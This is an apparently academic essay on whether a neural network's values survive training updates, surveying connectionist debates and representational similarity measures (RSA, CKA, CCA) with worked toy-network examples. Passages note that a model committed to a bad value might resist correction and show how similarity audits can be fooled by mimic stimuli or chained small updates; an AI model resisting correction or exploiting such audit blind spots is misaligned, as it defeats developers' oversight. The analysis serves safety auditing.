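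Developers who want assurance that a model is safe have to consider situations that haven't arisen yet. They need to know whether honesty would take priority when lying would be advantageous, whether a missing value is gone or only blocked, and what the model would favor if it could influence its own training. For this purpose, the core of the role has to include a minimum priority and probably some form of commitment. But commitment to a bad value could be unwelcome, because the model may resist correction.

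One could object that the identity of a value shouldn't depend on why we are asking. If it does, a network with the same weights can have lost its honesty value for the safety team's purposes and kept it for the sales team's. This objection is less serious than it sounds, because the two teams can agree about every disposition the update changed and disagree only about which dispositions "the honesty value" refers to. Bilgrami similarly holds that the situation settles which beliefs about sugar matter.

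It is dangerous, however, to attribute a value to a model for one purpose and then rely on that attribution for another. Suppose researchers find that a model consistently chooses training data that would keep it honest. On Lewis's account, this is strong evidence that the model values honesty. If the developers then announce that it values honesty, customers will expect it to tell them the truth, but the finding doesn't show that it will. Anyone who claims that a value survived an update therefore has to say which core they tested.

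The choice between parts of the role would matter much less if the different dispositions depended on a single state. Schroeder and Morillo both looked for one structure behind action, pleasure and attention, and Pacherie's appeal to causal structure suggests the same strategy. In a neural network, researchers could test this by checking whether the kind of intervention that changed questionnaire answers in Han and colleagues' experiment also changes what a model does when it has to give something up, how it judges other people's actions, and which training data it would choose for itself. If these all changed together, we could use the same state to predict behavior, assign blame and assess safety. If some changed without the others, "the honesty value" would be a name for several states, and an update could remove some and leave the others.

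## Adding one belief to a small network: Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990

To test whether a single state lies behind all the signs of an honesty value, researchers must be able to pick out that state inside the network. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks contain nothing that corresponds to a single belief. "Connectionism" is the approach that models thinking with neural networks, and "folk psychology" is common-sense psychology. Their examples are beliefs and memories, but they thought the argument extended straightforwardly to desires.

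### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon took common-sense psychology to assume *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause behavior and other such states. A state is semantically interpretable if we can express its content, such as that the train will be late. It is functionally discrete if it can appear, disappear or act on its own. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have that belief, but he can lose it without losing that knowledge.

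A discrete state can also play no part in a particular action or inference, even when it could have. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. Common sense allows that only her desire to talk to her assistant did so today. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying, and we expect there to be a fact about whether he inferred this from one belief, the other, or both.

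Earlier models of memory fit these assumptions. In a *semantic network*, each proposition has its own node with labeled links to concepts. A programmer can delete one proposition without changing the others, and a search can finish without activating a given proposition, such as that cats have paws.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey and colleagues built a network without such nodes. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition went in as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Dogs were 11000011, cats 11001100 and fish 11110000. The properties and the correct answers were:

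| Property | Digits | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | | false | true |
| eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | | | true |

The empty cells are combinations that Ramsey, Stich and Garon left out of training. They trained with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating weight updates, until every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. Network A also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

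They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and no separable part of B corresponded to the added proposition.

They drew two conclusions. First, it makes no sense to ask which stored belief caused an answer, because many weights and hidden units take part in every answer and each helps to store many propositions. Second, networks that "believe" dogs have fur share no *projectable* feature that network theory can describe, meaning no feature that could appear in a scientific law. Psychologists expect people who remember a fact to behave alike in certain ways because they remember it. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that A, B and every other network that stores the fact about dogs form only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

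The argument covers networks that meet three conditions. Their weights distribute information widely, their hidden units cannot easily be interpreted individually, and they model thinking itself rather than the machinery that carries it out. The second condition makes the networks *subsymbolic*, a term from Paul Smolensky. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks whose variables stand for finer features than the concepts people consciously use.

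Even for these networks, the thesis is only that beliefs don't exist if the networks turn out to be the best models of human belief. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether they are. Critics doubted that such small networks would scale up, or that they could learn a single fact as easily as Henry does when someone tells him where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues answered some of these doubts but pointed out that their thesis could be true even if the networks weren't the best models.

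If we are asking about an artificial network's own values, the network doesn't have to be a good model of a human mind. But we still have to find out whether its values are distributed and uninterpretable. In language models, values might be interpretable as directions in activation space even if no single unit is interpretable.

Beliefs could also exist even if common sense is wrong about them. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, which exist, whereas phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no general rule for telling such cases apart. Stich later concluded in *Do True Believers Exist?* that there may be no correct rule, in which case the claim that beliefs don't exist is probably neither true nor false. Lewis's definitions leave the same question open, because he never said how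 closely a state must fit a theory to be near enough. If a network's states fit our description of an honesty value badly, there may be no fact about whether the network has that value.

### Two networks, or one network twice

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of updating Network A. Comparing the two networks is therefore more like comparing two people with slightly different educations than comparing Henry before and after his nap. The comparison suits their second conclusion, which is about what different believers share, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when one network acquires a belief.

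A third network, trained on the original sixteen propositions from different starting weights, would have been a useful control. Its weights would probably have differed from A's in many places too, although it had learned nothing extra. Just reordering the four hidden units gives 24 arrangements of the weights that all produce the same answers. The differences between A and B therefore can't all be attributed to learning "Fish have eggs".

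We can add the seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", to A by changing eight of the network's 73 weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's sum). The ninth and tenth input units are off for all of the first sixteen propositions and on for "Fish have eggs". An input unit that is off sends nothing forward, so we can change the eight weights from those two units without affecting any of A's sixteen answers. We can choose these weights so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have fins", which A accepts. Restoring the eight old weights removes the new belief. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, instead summarizes the experiment as if adding the proposition would mean rearranging the whole network.

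Backpropagation would change more than those eight weights, because it adjusts every weight that contributed to the error. So the new belief has no separate part of the network partly because of how the network learned. But changing those eight alone works only because eggs have two digits of their own. The same eight weights would also affect "Dogs have eggs", and there are no such spare weights for "Cats have legs".

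The digits may also explain why nobody could find sixteen separate beliefs in Network A. In every true proposition about dogs or cats, at least four of the property's last six digits are ones, while in every true proposition about fish in the original set, exactly two are. The false propositions break this pattern. A network could therefore get all sixteen answers right by learning one rule, which also gives the right answers for cats' legs and scales. I don't know whether A learned this rule, but if it did, it didn't need to store the sixteen propositions separately.

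This matters for values because a value is supposed to apply across many situations, so it is more like the rule than like one of the sixteen propositions. If developers train a model on thousands of honest answers, we shouldn't expect to find a separate state for each answer. Failing to find them wouldn't be evidence against a single state that favors honesty in all the answers.

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich (1994) points out that a network's hidden activations change gradually during training. Comparing a network with itself over time therefore also raises the questions of when it starts to represent a pattern and whether it represents the pattern better as its answers improve. If representation comes in degrees, a network doesn't acquire a belief at any particular update. This is less troubling for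 values, since we already think of them as growing stronger or weaker.

### Codes that nobody has found yet

Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that their networks might store beliefs discretely in a way nobody has found yet. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where the sentence would be hard to find, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase it and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a hidden code of this kind and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They put the burden of proof on the critics. That was fair when nobody had a method for finding such codes, but it makes the argument depend on how hard people have looked for them.

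A more specific proposal was that each belief is a pattern of activation. When network A was given "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently out of 100), which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. You have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but you probably hadn't thought about it today. A network also has only one activation pattern at a time, while a person has a great many beliefs. The reply applies equally to values, which have to last by definition.

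The next proposal, similar to one from Block and the philosopher Frank Jackson, is that a belief is the network's lasting *disposition* to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but did not accept that they can act separately. They saw no way to say whether the network's dispositions to respond to two propositions play a part when it responds to a third. Clouseau can reason from his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel, and they thought nothing in Network A could correspond to this difference.

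### Causes without separate parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a missing step in the argument for the first conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a given proposition plays no causal role because no discrete part of the network represents that proposition. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to cause anything, and they never argue for that.

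A spread-out version of the test network illustrates her point. It gives every option the same score as the original, 2.1h + 1.4b:

p = ReLU(0.8h + 0.4b)

q = ReLU(0.7h + 0.6b)

score = 1.4p + 1.4q

Neither unit is dedicated to honesty, and the honest option A still beats the beneficial option B if we switch off either one. But we can remove honesty's contribution by subtracting 0.8h from p and 0.7h from q. A's score then falls from 2.1 to 0 while B's stays at 1.4, so B wins. The response to honesty therefore caused A to win, even though it is spread across both units.

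The subtraction works well because the effects of honesty and benefit add up. In Network A, by contrast, having legs counts in favor of a claim about dogs and against one about fish, so its contribution has no fixed direction. In *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, Haybron (2000) similarly argues that any problem with citing particular stored information as a cause arises because the same weights store many things at once, rather than because each thing is spread over many weights.

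Egan adds that a cause at one level of science needn't correspond to a single thing at a lower level. A gene can cause sickle cell anemia even if the structure that realizes it is of no special interest to biochemists. The example is awkward, since biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but the general point doesn't depend on it. She also thinks our common-sense understanding of beliefs includes no assumptions about how the brain stores them. Children of six or seven are good at explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, without knowing what beliefs and desires are made of.

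On her view, common sense does require the causes of behavior to be internal. If Martians controlled a robot's every movement from a distance, the robot wouldn't have beliefs of its own, however human its behavior. Her answer carries over to values, with the same condition. If a separate filter deletes every false sentence before a model's answers reach the user, the answers will be honest, but the model might not value honesty.

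Network theorists also tried to answer the argument with a working example. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, understood Ramsey and colleagues to be claiming that if the same units and connections store several representations, all of those representations are active whenever one is. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. We might still suspect that whatever is discrete in such an example isn't really distributed. That suspicion seems reasonable for my eight weights for "Fish have eggs", because none of the other sixteen propositions uses them.

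Clark proposed to identify which beliefs caused an action by asking whether it would have happened without them. If I see a car crash and call for help, my belief about the crash caused the call because I wouldn't have called without it. My belief that cats have fur didn't cause the call, because I would have called anyway. This test doesn't require a separate part for each belief. Stich replied that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough to produce the same result. Even if Clouseau used only his belief about the train to reach his conclusion, he might have reached it without that belief by remembering that the hotel was closed.

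This problem often arises with values, because options often have several merits. Suppose an option that is both honest and beneficial (h = 1, b = 1) competes with one that is neither. It wins by 3.5 to 0. It would still win by 1.4 without its honesty and by 2.1 without its benefit, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that neither mattered. It is better to ask how much each contributed, which here is 2.1 for honesty and 1.4 for benefit. But this approach doesn't allow for a value that is present but idle, as Alice's wish to send e-mail was. A network with a gate on v, like the one in the discussion of blocked values, does allow for this, because v plays no part in the choice while the gate is closed.

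Corbí questions whether common-sense beliefs are as discrete as the argument requires. A belief explains an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and if that background changed enough, the belief and its causal role would change too. He therefore expects a *moderate* holism in both people and networks, in which most new information makes only a small difference to what was already there. This is a plausible description of Change 1, but it depends on the size of the update, which Corbí doesn't say how to measure.

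Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures* and treats talk of beliefs as a comment on the skills of a whole person or system. Those skills may depend on many specialized networks, none of which stores the belief. If we apply this view to values, we can say that a model values honesty without finding an honesty state inside it. The view is less helpful for determining whether an update has removed the value or only blocked it.

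### What two believers have in common

Smolensky replied to the second conclusion, that networks with the same belief share nothing that network theory can describe, in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology: A case for belief*. One way to make such a case is to treat a network's weights and biases as a point in a space with one dimension for each. The networks that accept "Dogs have fur" then occupy a region of that space. If they had no hidden units, their shared feature could be a single inequality. The eight weights from the input units that are on, plus the output bias, would have to add up to more than about 2.2 to give an output above 0.9 with the usual S-shaped output function.

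However, no network of that kind could learn all sixteen propositions, because legs would have to raise the output more than scales do for dogs but less for fish, and a simple sum can't do both. In a network with hidden units, the region has a complicated shape, but we can still define it by the output it guarantees. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this definition only restates the fact that the networks accept the proposition. To support a law, the shared feature would have to predict something besides that acceptance, as we expect an honesty value to predict both truthful answers and a refusal to falsify records.

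Clark used *cluster analysis* to look for a shared feature in the hidden units' activations. Researchers give a trained network many inputs and record the hidden activations for each. They group the two most similar patterns, then the next most similar patterns or groups, and continue until they have a tree. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the distances between patterns, so two networks with very different-looking weights can have the same tree. If networks that believe dogs have fur group their inputs in similar ways, they share a feature and are a less chaotic set than they seemed. Later methods compare whole networks by these distances without building a tree.

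The tree may reflect the data more than the network. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) describes how cluster analyses seemed to offer a link between symbols and networks, then reconsiders them in light of other research on how linguistic categories can arise. In Ramsey and colleagues' encoding, "fur" differs from "fleas" in two digits and from "legs" in four before any training, so a cluster that puts fur with fleas might reflect only the encoding.

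Cluster analysis also carries over poorly from beliefs to values, for the same reason that covariation did. Changing v's outgoing weight from 2 to −2 makes the test network choose against honesty, but it changes none of the hidden activations, so the cluster tree stays the same. For values, we also have to compare how the grouped activations affect the choice.

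## Similar instead of identical: comparing the geometry of representations

Clusters of hidden activations are also the basis of a theory of meaning, which the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). On this theory, a network's state gets its content from its position in *activation space*, which has one dimension for each hidden unit. In the test network, the honest option A gives v = 1.0 and u = 0.1, so it sits at (1.0, 0.1), and the beneficial option B sits at (0.2, 1.0). Points that lie close together have similar contents, so if an update moves a point slightly, its content changes slightly. This *state-space semantics* seemed to supply the degrees of similarity that Block and Harman wanted to use instead of sameness of meaning.

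However, a position only has meaning relative to a set of dimensions, and Fodor and Lepore based an objection on this in *Holism* (1992). Two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. For example, one dimension of a space for faces might be nose width. Before comparing your concept of a face with mine, we would have to establish that one of your dimensions also means nose width. This brings back the problem of deciding when two meanings are the same, which similarity was supposed to avoid.

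Two networks with different numbers of hidden units have different numbers of dimensions, so their dimensions can't all be paired up. A network has the same number of dimensions before and after an update, but matching them by name can mislead, because v tracks mainly honesty before Change 4 and mainly benefit after it.

### Correlating the distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we don't have to match the dimensions at all. They agreed that content depends on how the points in a space lie relative to one another, but argued that we can compare those relations directly:

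1. Give both networks the same m stimuli and record the hidden activations for each.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns, which gives m(m−1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole space leaves the distances in it unchanged. Enlarging a whole space multiplies every distance by the same number, which doesn't affect the correlation. The comparison also works when the two networks have different numbers of units.

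Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different senses. The "real" encoding represented the light measured at twelve wavelengths as twelve numbers between 0 and 1. The binary encoding turned the same readings into 96 binary digits, and the Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump of activity. The sequential encoding gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627.

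They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on the binary, real and Gaussian encodings had correlations above 0.8 with one another. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from three to ten, and networks with the same encoding still had an average correlation of about 0.93. These networks shared a geometry even though their weights and sometimes their sizes differed, whereas Ramsey, Stich and Garon had thought that networks with the same knowledge share nothing that network theory can describe.

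The agreement between encodings is less impressive than it looks. Before training, the distances between the real inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with those between the Gaussian inputs, and the distances between the binary inputs had correlations of about 0.6 with both. The sequential encoding was a harder test because its distances were almost unrelated to the others, and its hidden layers agreed less well with theirs. In the second experiment, the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. All the networks also had to produce the same five labels, so training favors grouping samples by color whatever the encoding.

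### Similar in which respect?

Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the challenge. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed for two reasons.

The first problem is that similarity can't replace sameness in explanations. If someone wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, we can explain why they go there. If they know the shop sells only zircons, the explanation fails, however similar zircons are to diamonds. A landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without the tiger, but an animal needs to respond to the two differently. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal.

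A developer who compares two language models has the same problem. Suppose the developer uses 1,000 prompts, and the ten that matter for honesty give the model a chance to gain by lying. Only about 2% of the pairs of prompts include any of those ten, so the models could treat the ten prompts quite differently and still have very similar geometries overall.

Fodor and Lepore's second reason is that Laakso and Cottrell compared the wrong kind of space. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness or weight, while the dimensions of an activation space are units, so similar patterns of activation needn't have similar contents. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock seem different, even though they match on the three dimensions that both people use.

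This example is a better objection to Churchland than to Laakso and Cottrell. Churchland suggested comparing a smaller space with the matching part of a larger one, which would leave out the extra dimension. Laakso and Cottrell's distances include every hidden unit, so the odd belief could show up as a different distance between rocks and turtles if the stimuli included both.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern of activity in a few neurons causes an animal to flee. If we put those neurons into a larger brain and keep the connections among them, the same pattern might have a different effect, or none, because its effect depends on what else the neurons are connected to. Similarly, distances between hidden activations don't depend on the weights that lead out of the hidden layer. Like cluster trees, they stay the same if v's outgoing weight changes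 from 2 to −2, so they describe only half of v's functional role.

### From color samples to brains and deep networks

Neuroscientists also couldn't say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which point in a brain scan. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues addressed this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which gave the method its name, now often shortened to RSA. Researchers record the brain's pattern of activity for each stimulus and calculate how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, for instance as 1 minus their correlation. They put the results in a table, make the same table for the model, and compare the two. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain that this removes the need to map points in the scan onto units of the model. A slide in Kriegeskorte's *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (2015) lists a 2000 paper by Laakso and Cottrell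 among the earlier work.

The most common measure in machine learning today is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of activations in the first network, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after we subtract each column's average. Let Y be the same table for the second network. The simplest version, linear CKA, is

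CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring all the entries of a table, adding them up and taking the square root. The numerator is large if units in one network vary together with units in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

An equivalent formula shows the connection to RSA. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K measures how similar two stimuli are in the first network, and L does the same for the second. Then

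CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. Other versions of CKA measure the similarity of two stimuli differently and center K and L afterwards.

Any such measure ignores some differences between networks, and Kornblith and colleagues made a case for which ones it should ignore. Linear CKA gives the same score if the activation space is rotated, which includes reordering the units, or if all activations are multiplied by the same positive number. The score can change if only one unit's activation is multiplied, as in Change 3. An older method, *canonical correlation analysis* or CCA, finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. Its result is unaffected by Change 3 or any other invertible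 linear transformation, meaning any reversible way of replacing the activations with weighted sums of them.

Kornblith and colleagues gave three reasons against ignoring all invertible linear transformations, as CCA does, even though the next layer's weights can always compensate for such a transformation and leave the output unchanged. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure like CCA generally gives every network the same score, because some linear transformation can turn almost any table of activations into any other. Second, training is sensitive to scale, so two networks that differ only by a linear transformation may go on to learn different things. Wang's example of eight units that start with identical contributions also illustrates this. Third, networks with different starting weights tend to share the directions in which their activations vary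 most, but CCA gives those directions no more weight than the others.

They also couldn't keep only CCA's tolerance of rotations and of changes to the scale of single units. We can build any invertible linear transformation by rotating, rescaling units and rotating again, so a measure that ignores both kinds of change must ignore all invertible linear transformations.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with a measure based on linear regression, and 1.4% and 10.6% with two versions of CCA. This is good evidence that CKA can match corresponding layers, but much weaker evidence that it can detect whether an update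 has changed what one layer does, because that is a finer distinction.

### A harmless rescaling and a harmful swap

We apply these measures to the test network with three stimuli: A, B and an option C that is both honest and beneficial (h = 1, b = 1). The first three columns give the distances between hidden activations. The last two compare each network with the original, first by Laakso and Cottrell's correlation and then by linear CKA.

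| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Distance correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Change 1 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Change 2 | 1.88 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Change 3 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Change 4 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

By the distance correlation, Change 3 is the largest change, although it alters no score or choice. It is larger even than Change 4, which replaces honesty with benefit. This is only an illustration, because three stimuli give only three distances and the exact numbers mean little. But the cause is general. Doubling v's activation stretches the space in one direction.

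Linear CKA puts Changes 3 and 4 in the right order here, but only because Change 3 is a mild rescaling. If we multiply v's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the network still makes the same choices, but CKA falls to 0.71, below its score for Change 4.

CCA has the opposite problem of being too permissive. It gives all four changes a perfect score, and would do so for any number of stimuli as long as h and b are never negative. Before and after each change, v and u are two different weighted sums of h and b, so we can always recover the old activations from the new ones. CCA therefore gives a perfect score to the rescaling in Change 3, as it should, but also to the swap in Change 4, which it should not.

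No measure based only on the hidden activations can be used to explain why Change 3 is harmless and Change 4 isn't. Both transform the activations linearly, but v's outgoing weight compensates for the transformation in Change 3 and stays the same in Change 4. So we could multiply each activation by its outgoing weight before measuring the distances. The distance correlations for Changes 1 to 4 are then 0.999, 0.63, 1 and −0.79, which is a much more sensible order.

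This repair still can't detect a change in v's outgoing weight from 2 to −2, because the change only reflects the space, and reflections preserve distances. It also requires the hidden units to feed directly into the score. In a deep network, a unit's effects pass through many later layers, and we measure them by intervening on the unit.

The result for Change 5 depends on what counts as the same stimulus. If we give both networks the same input numbers, all the distances match and every measure gives a perfect score. If we instead give them the same options, including a convincing lie with no benefit, the lie moves from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.1). The honest option, A, is at the same point, so the distance between the two shrinks from 1.00 to zero.

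### High scores from different mechanisms

Two systems can differ greatly even when their similarity score is very high. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by building networks that used almost none of the information in the images they classified.

The researchers first trained an ordinary network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and airplanes. They then trained a second network on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each. The pixel's position indicated the category, and the researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between the categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified the altered photographs perfectly, but without the pixel it did little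 better than guessing.

On the altered photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues call this a *mimic effect*. When they trained other networks with pixel positions that didn't resemble the first network's geometry, the scores were much lower. The score for the mimic also fell when they removed the pixel from the test photographs. They call this dependence on the choice of stimuli a *modulation effect*.

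They got similar results with brains. Networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as networks trained on natural images did. But the researchers had again arranged the patches to imitate the brain's geometry, which makes the match rather artificial. Their last experiment partly addresses this worry. They placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy, with animate things toward the bottom and inanimate things toward the top, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the human visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did. Many features of natural images probably follow the same hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in shape, color and texture.

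These experiments show that a high score is compatible with very different mechanisms, but they don't show how often that happens in published comparisons. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to find the actual confounding feature in a given case. They still recommend RSA for comparing a system with hypotheses stated in advance.

Someone who agrees with Churchland could accept the mimic as a genuine match. If content is just a state's position relative to other states, two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even under this definition, whether two systems match depends on which stimuli are used. For values, the more serious problem is that the definition would treat a network that relies on a giveaway as equivalent to one that doesn't, as long as the giveaway is present.

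The test network can produce a mimic effect without any special training. If every option in the test set is exactly as beneficial as it is honest (h = b), then v equals 1.2h both in the original network and after Change 4, and u is also unchanged. Every activation is identical, so any similarity measure must give a perfect score. An auditor who wants to know whether a model values honesty or something that usually goes with it has to include options where the two differ.

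A single extreme stimulus can have almost the same effect. If we add an option with h = 10 and b = 10 to A, B and C, linear CKA for Change 4 rises from 0.74 to 0.996, and the distance correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.998. The distances to the extreme option are so much larger than the rest that they almost determine the result, and Change 4 doesn't move that option.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) analyzes this kind of sensitivity and also shows that one can often change a CKA score considerably while leaving a model's behavior nearly the same. A developer who chooses or reports the score could therefore adjust it without improving the model.

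*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) had already proposed judging the measures by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network does and not to other changes. It found that the common measures had different weaknesses and that all of them failed in some settings. Changes 3 and 4 are a small version of that test, in which CCA misses Change 4 and the distance correlation responds too strongly to Change 3.

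### More than thirty measures

Researchers still use these measures despite the criticisms. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as one of the most widely used and lists several variants meant to make it more robust or to suit particular settings. *RL's Razor* (2025), which examines why one kind of training makes models forget less than another, gives the formula for a variant that counts only pairs of stimuli that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both networks. This variant therefore compares small neighborhoods instead of the overall layout. In the example with the extreme option, it would reduce the influence of the long distances, but it wouldn't help with the options for which h = b, because there the activations really are the same.

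In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams reports that a recent review counted well over 30 methods for comparing representations. Many are closely related. RSA and CKA, for example, are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. The choice of method can still matter. In the test network, Laakso and Cottrell's version and linear CKA give opposite answers about whether Change 3 or Change 4 is larger.

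Williams also separates measures of geometry from measures of prediction, which assess how well we can calculate one system's activity from the other's. Prediction can work in only one direction. If an update added a third hidden unit that responded to something new, we could predict the old activations from the new ones but not the reverse. A developer could use a measure of prediction to check whether the old information is still there. Neither kind of measure shows whether the network still uses that information.

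Williams advises reporting several measures, because no single number can capture everything about a comparison, and valuing scores only as far as they help us understand mechanisms. Reporting several would at least have revealed the disagreement about Changes 3 and 4. But if one measure registers a change in a network and another doesn't, averaging them would only hide the disagreement, and we need some further reason to trust one of them about values.

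### Eight small steps

Even if we had a measure we trusted, we would still have to decide how similar is similar enough. Sameness is transitive, so if one network has the same value as a second, and the second has the same value as a third, then the first and third have the same value. Similarity above a threshold doesn't always carry over this way. In Fodor and Lepore's example, cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't similar to explosions.

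In that example, the respect in which things are similar changes along the way, but the same failure happens when it stays fixed. Suppose a developer accepts an update if the distance correlation between the new version and the previous one is at least 0.9, and counts the honesty value as the same whenever an update passes. Training then reaches Change 2 in eight steps the size of Change 1. The first step scores 0.94 and the later ones score higher, so all eight pass, but Change 2 has a correlation of only 0.61 with the original. The honesty value therefore counts as the same as at the start if the developer follows the chain of accepted updates, but not if they compare the final version with the original directly.

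We can calculate how much a series of passes guarantees. Williams recommends measures that are true distances, so that the distance from the first version to the third can't exceed the sum of the two steps between them. We can turn a correlation into such a distance by taking the angle whose cosine is the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so two updates that just pass at 0.9 could take the network up to 52 degrees from where it started, a correlation of 0.62. After seven, the limit is more than 180 degrees, so the passes no longer guarantee anything.

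To guarantee a correlation of 0.9 with the original after eight updates, each update must have a correlation above 0.998 with the previous version. For 10,000 updates, each correlation must be within about a billionth of 1. In a 16-bit format like bf16, the smallest representable change to a number near 1 is far larger than that.

The alternative is to compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the version an auditor approved. The second of the eight steps then fails, with a correlation of 0.84. This also removes the problem with transitivity, because all versions close enough to the reference belong to one group, and belonging to the same group is transitive.

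A fixed reference has its own problems. Two versions can each be close to the reference but further from each other. If we accept any b-to-u weight within 0.1 of the original, 0.9 and 1.1 both pass, although they differ by 0.2. Somebody also has to choose the reference, and a different choice would move the boundary. Faults in the measure also matter more. Many small rescalings, each too slight to matter when we compare neighboring versions, can add up to a low score against the reference even though the network makes all the same choices.

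Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful for finding the update that caused a problem. If Change 4 happens in a single step, its score of 0.41 identifies that update. Comparing with the fixed reference would also detect the change, but if the network had already drifted below the threshold, another failure wouldn't single out this update.

The two comparisons measure different things when a value goes away and comes back. Suppose training raises the b-to-u weight to 1.8 and then lowers it to 1.0 again. The final network matches the reference exactly because it has the original weights, but the step-by-step record contains sixteen changes. If a value is whatever fills a certain role, the network ends with the value it started with, whatever happened in between. But explaining a refusal in June by an honesty value from January relies on the chain of states in between, so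 resemblance isn't enough.

A developer who promises customers that a model will stay close to a named version has to keep a copy of that version and the stimuli used to compare it with later ones. The stimuli have to be the same each time because a different set can change the similarity score even when neither network has changed.

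## Same computation at a coarser level: causal abstraction

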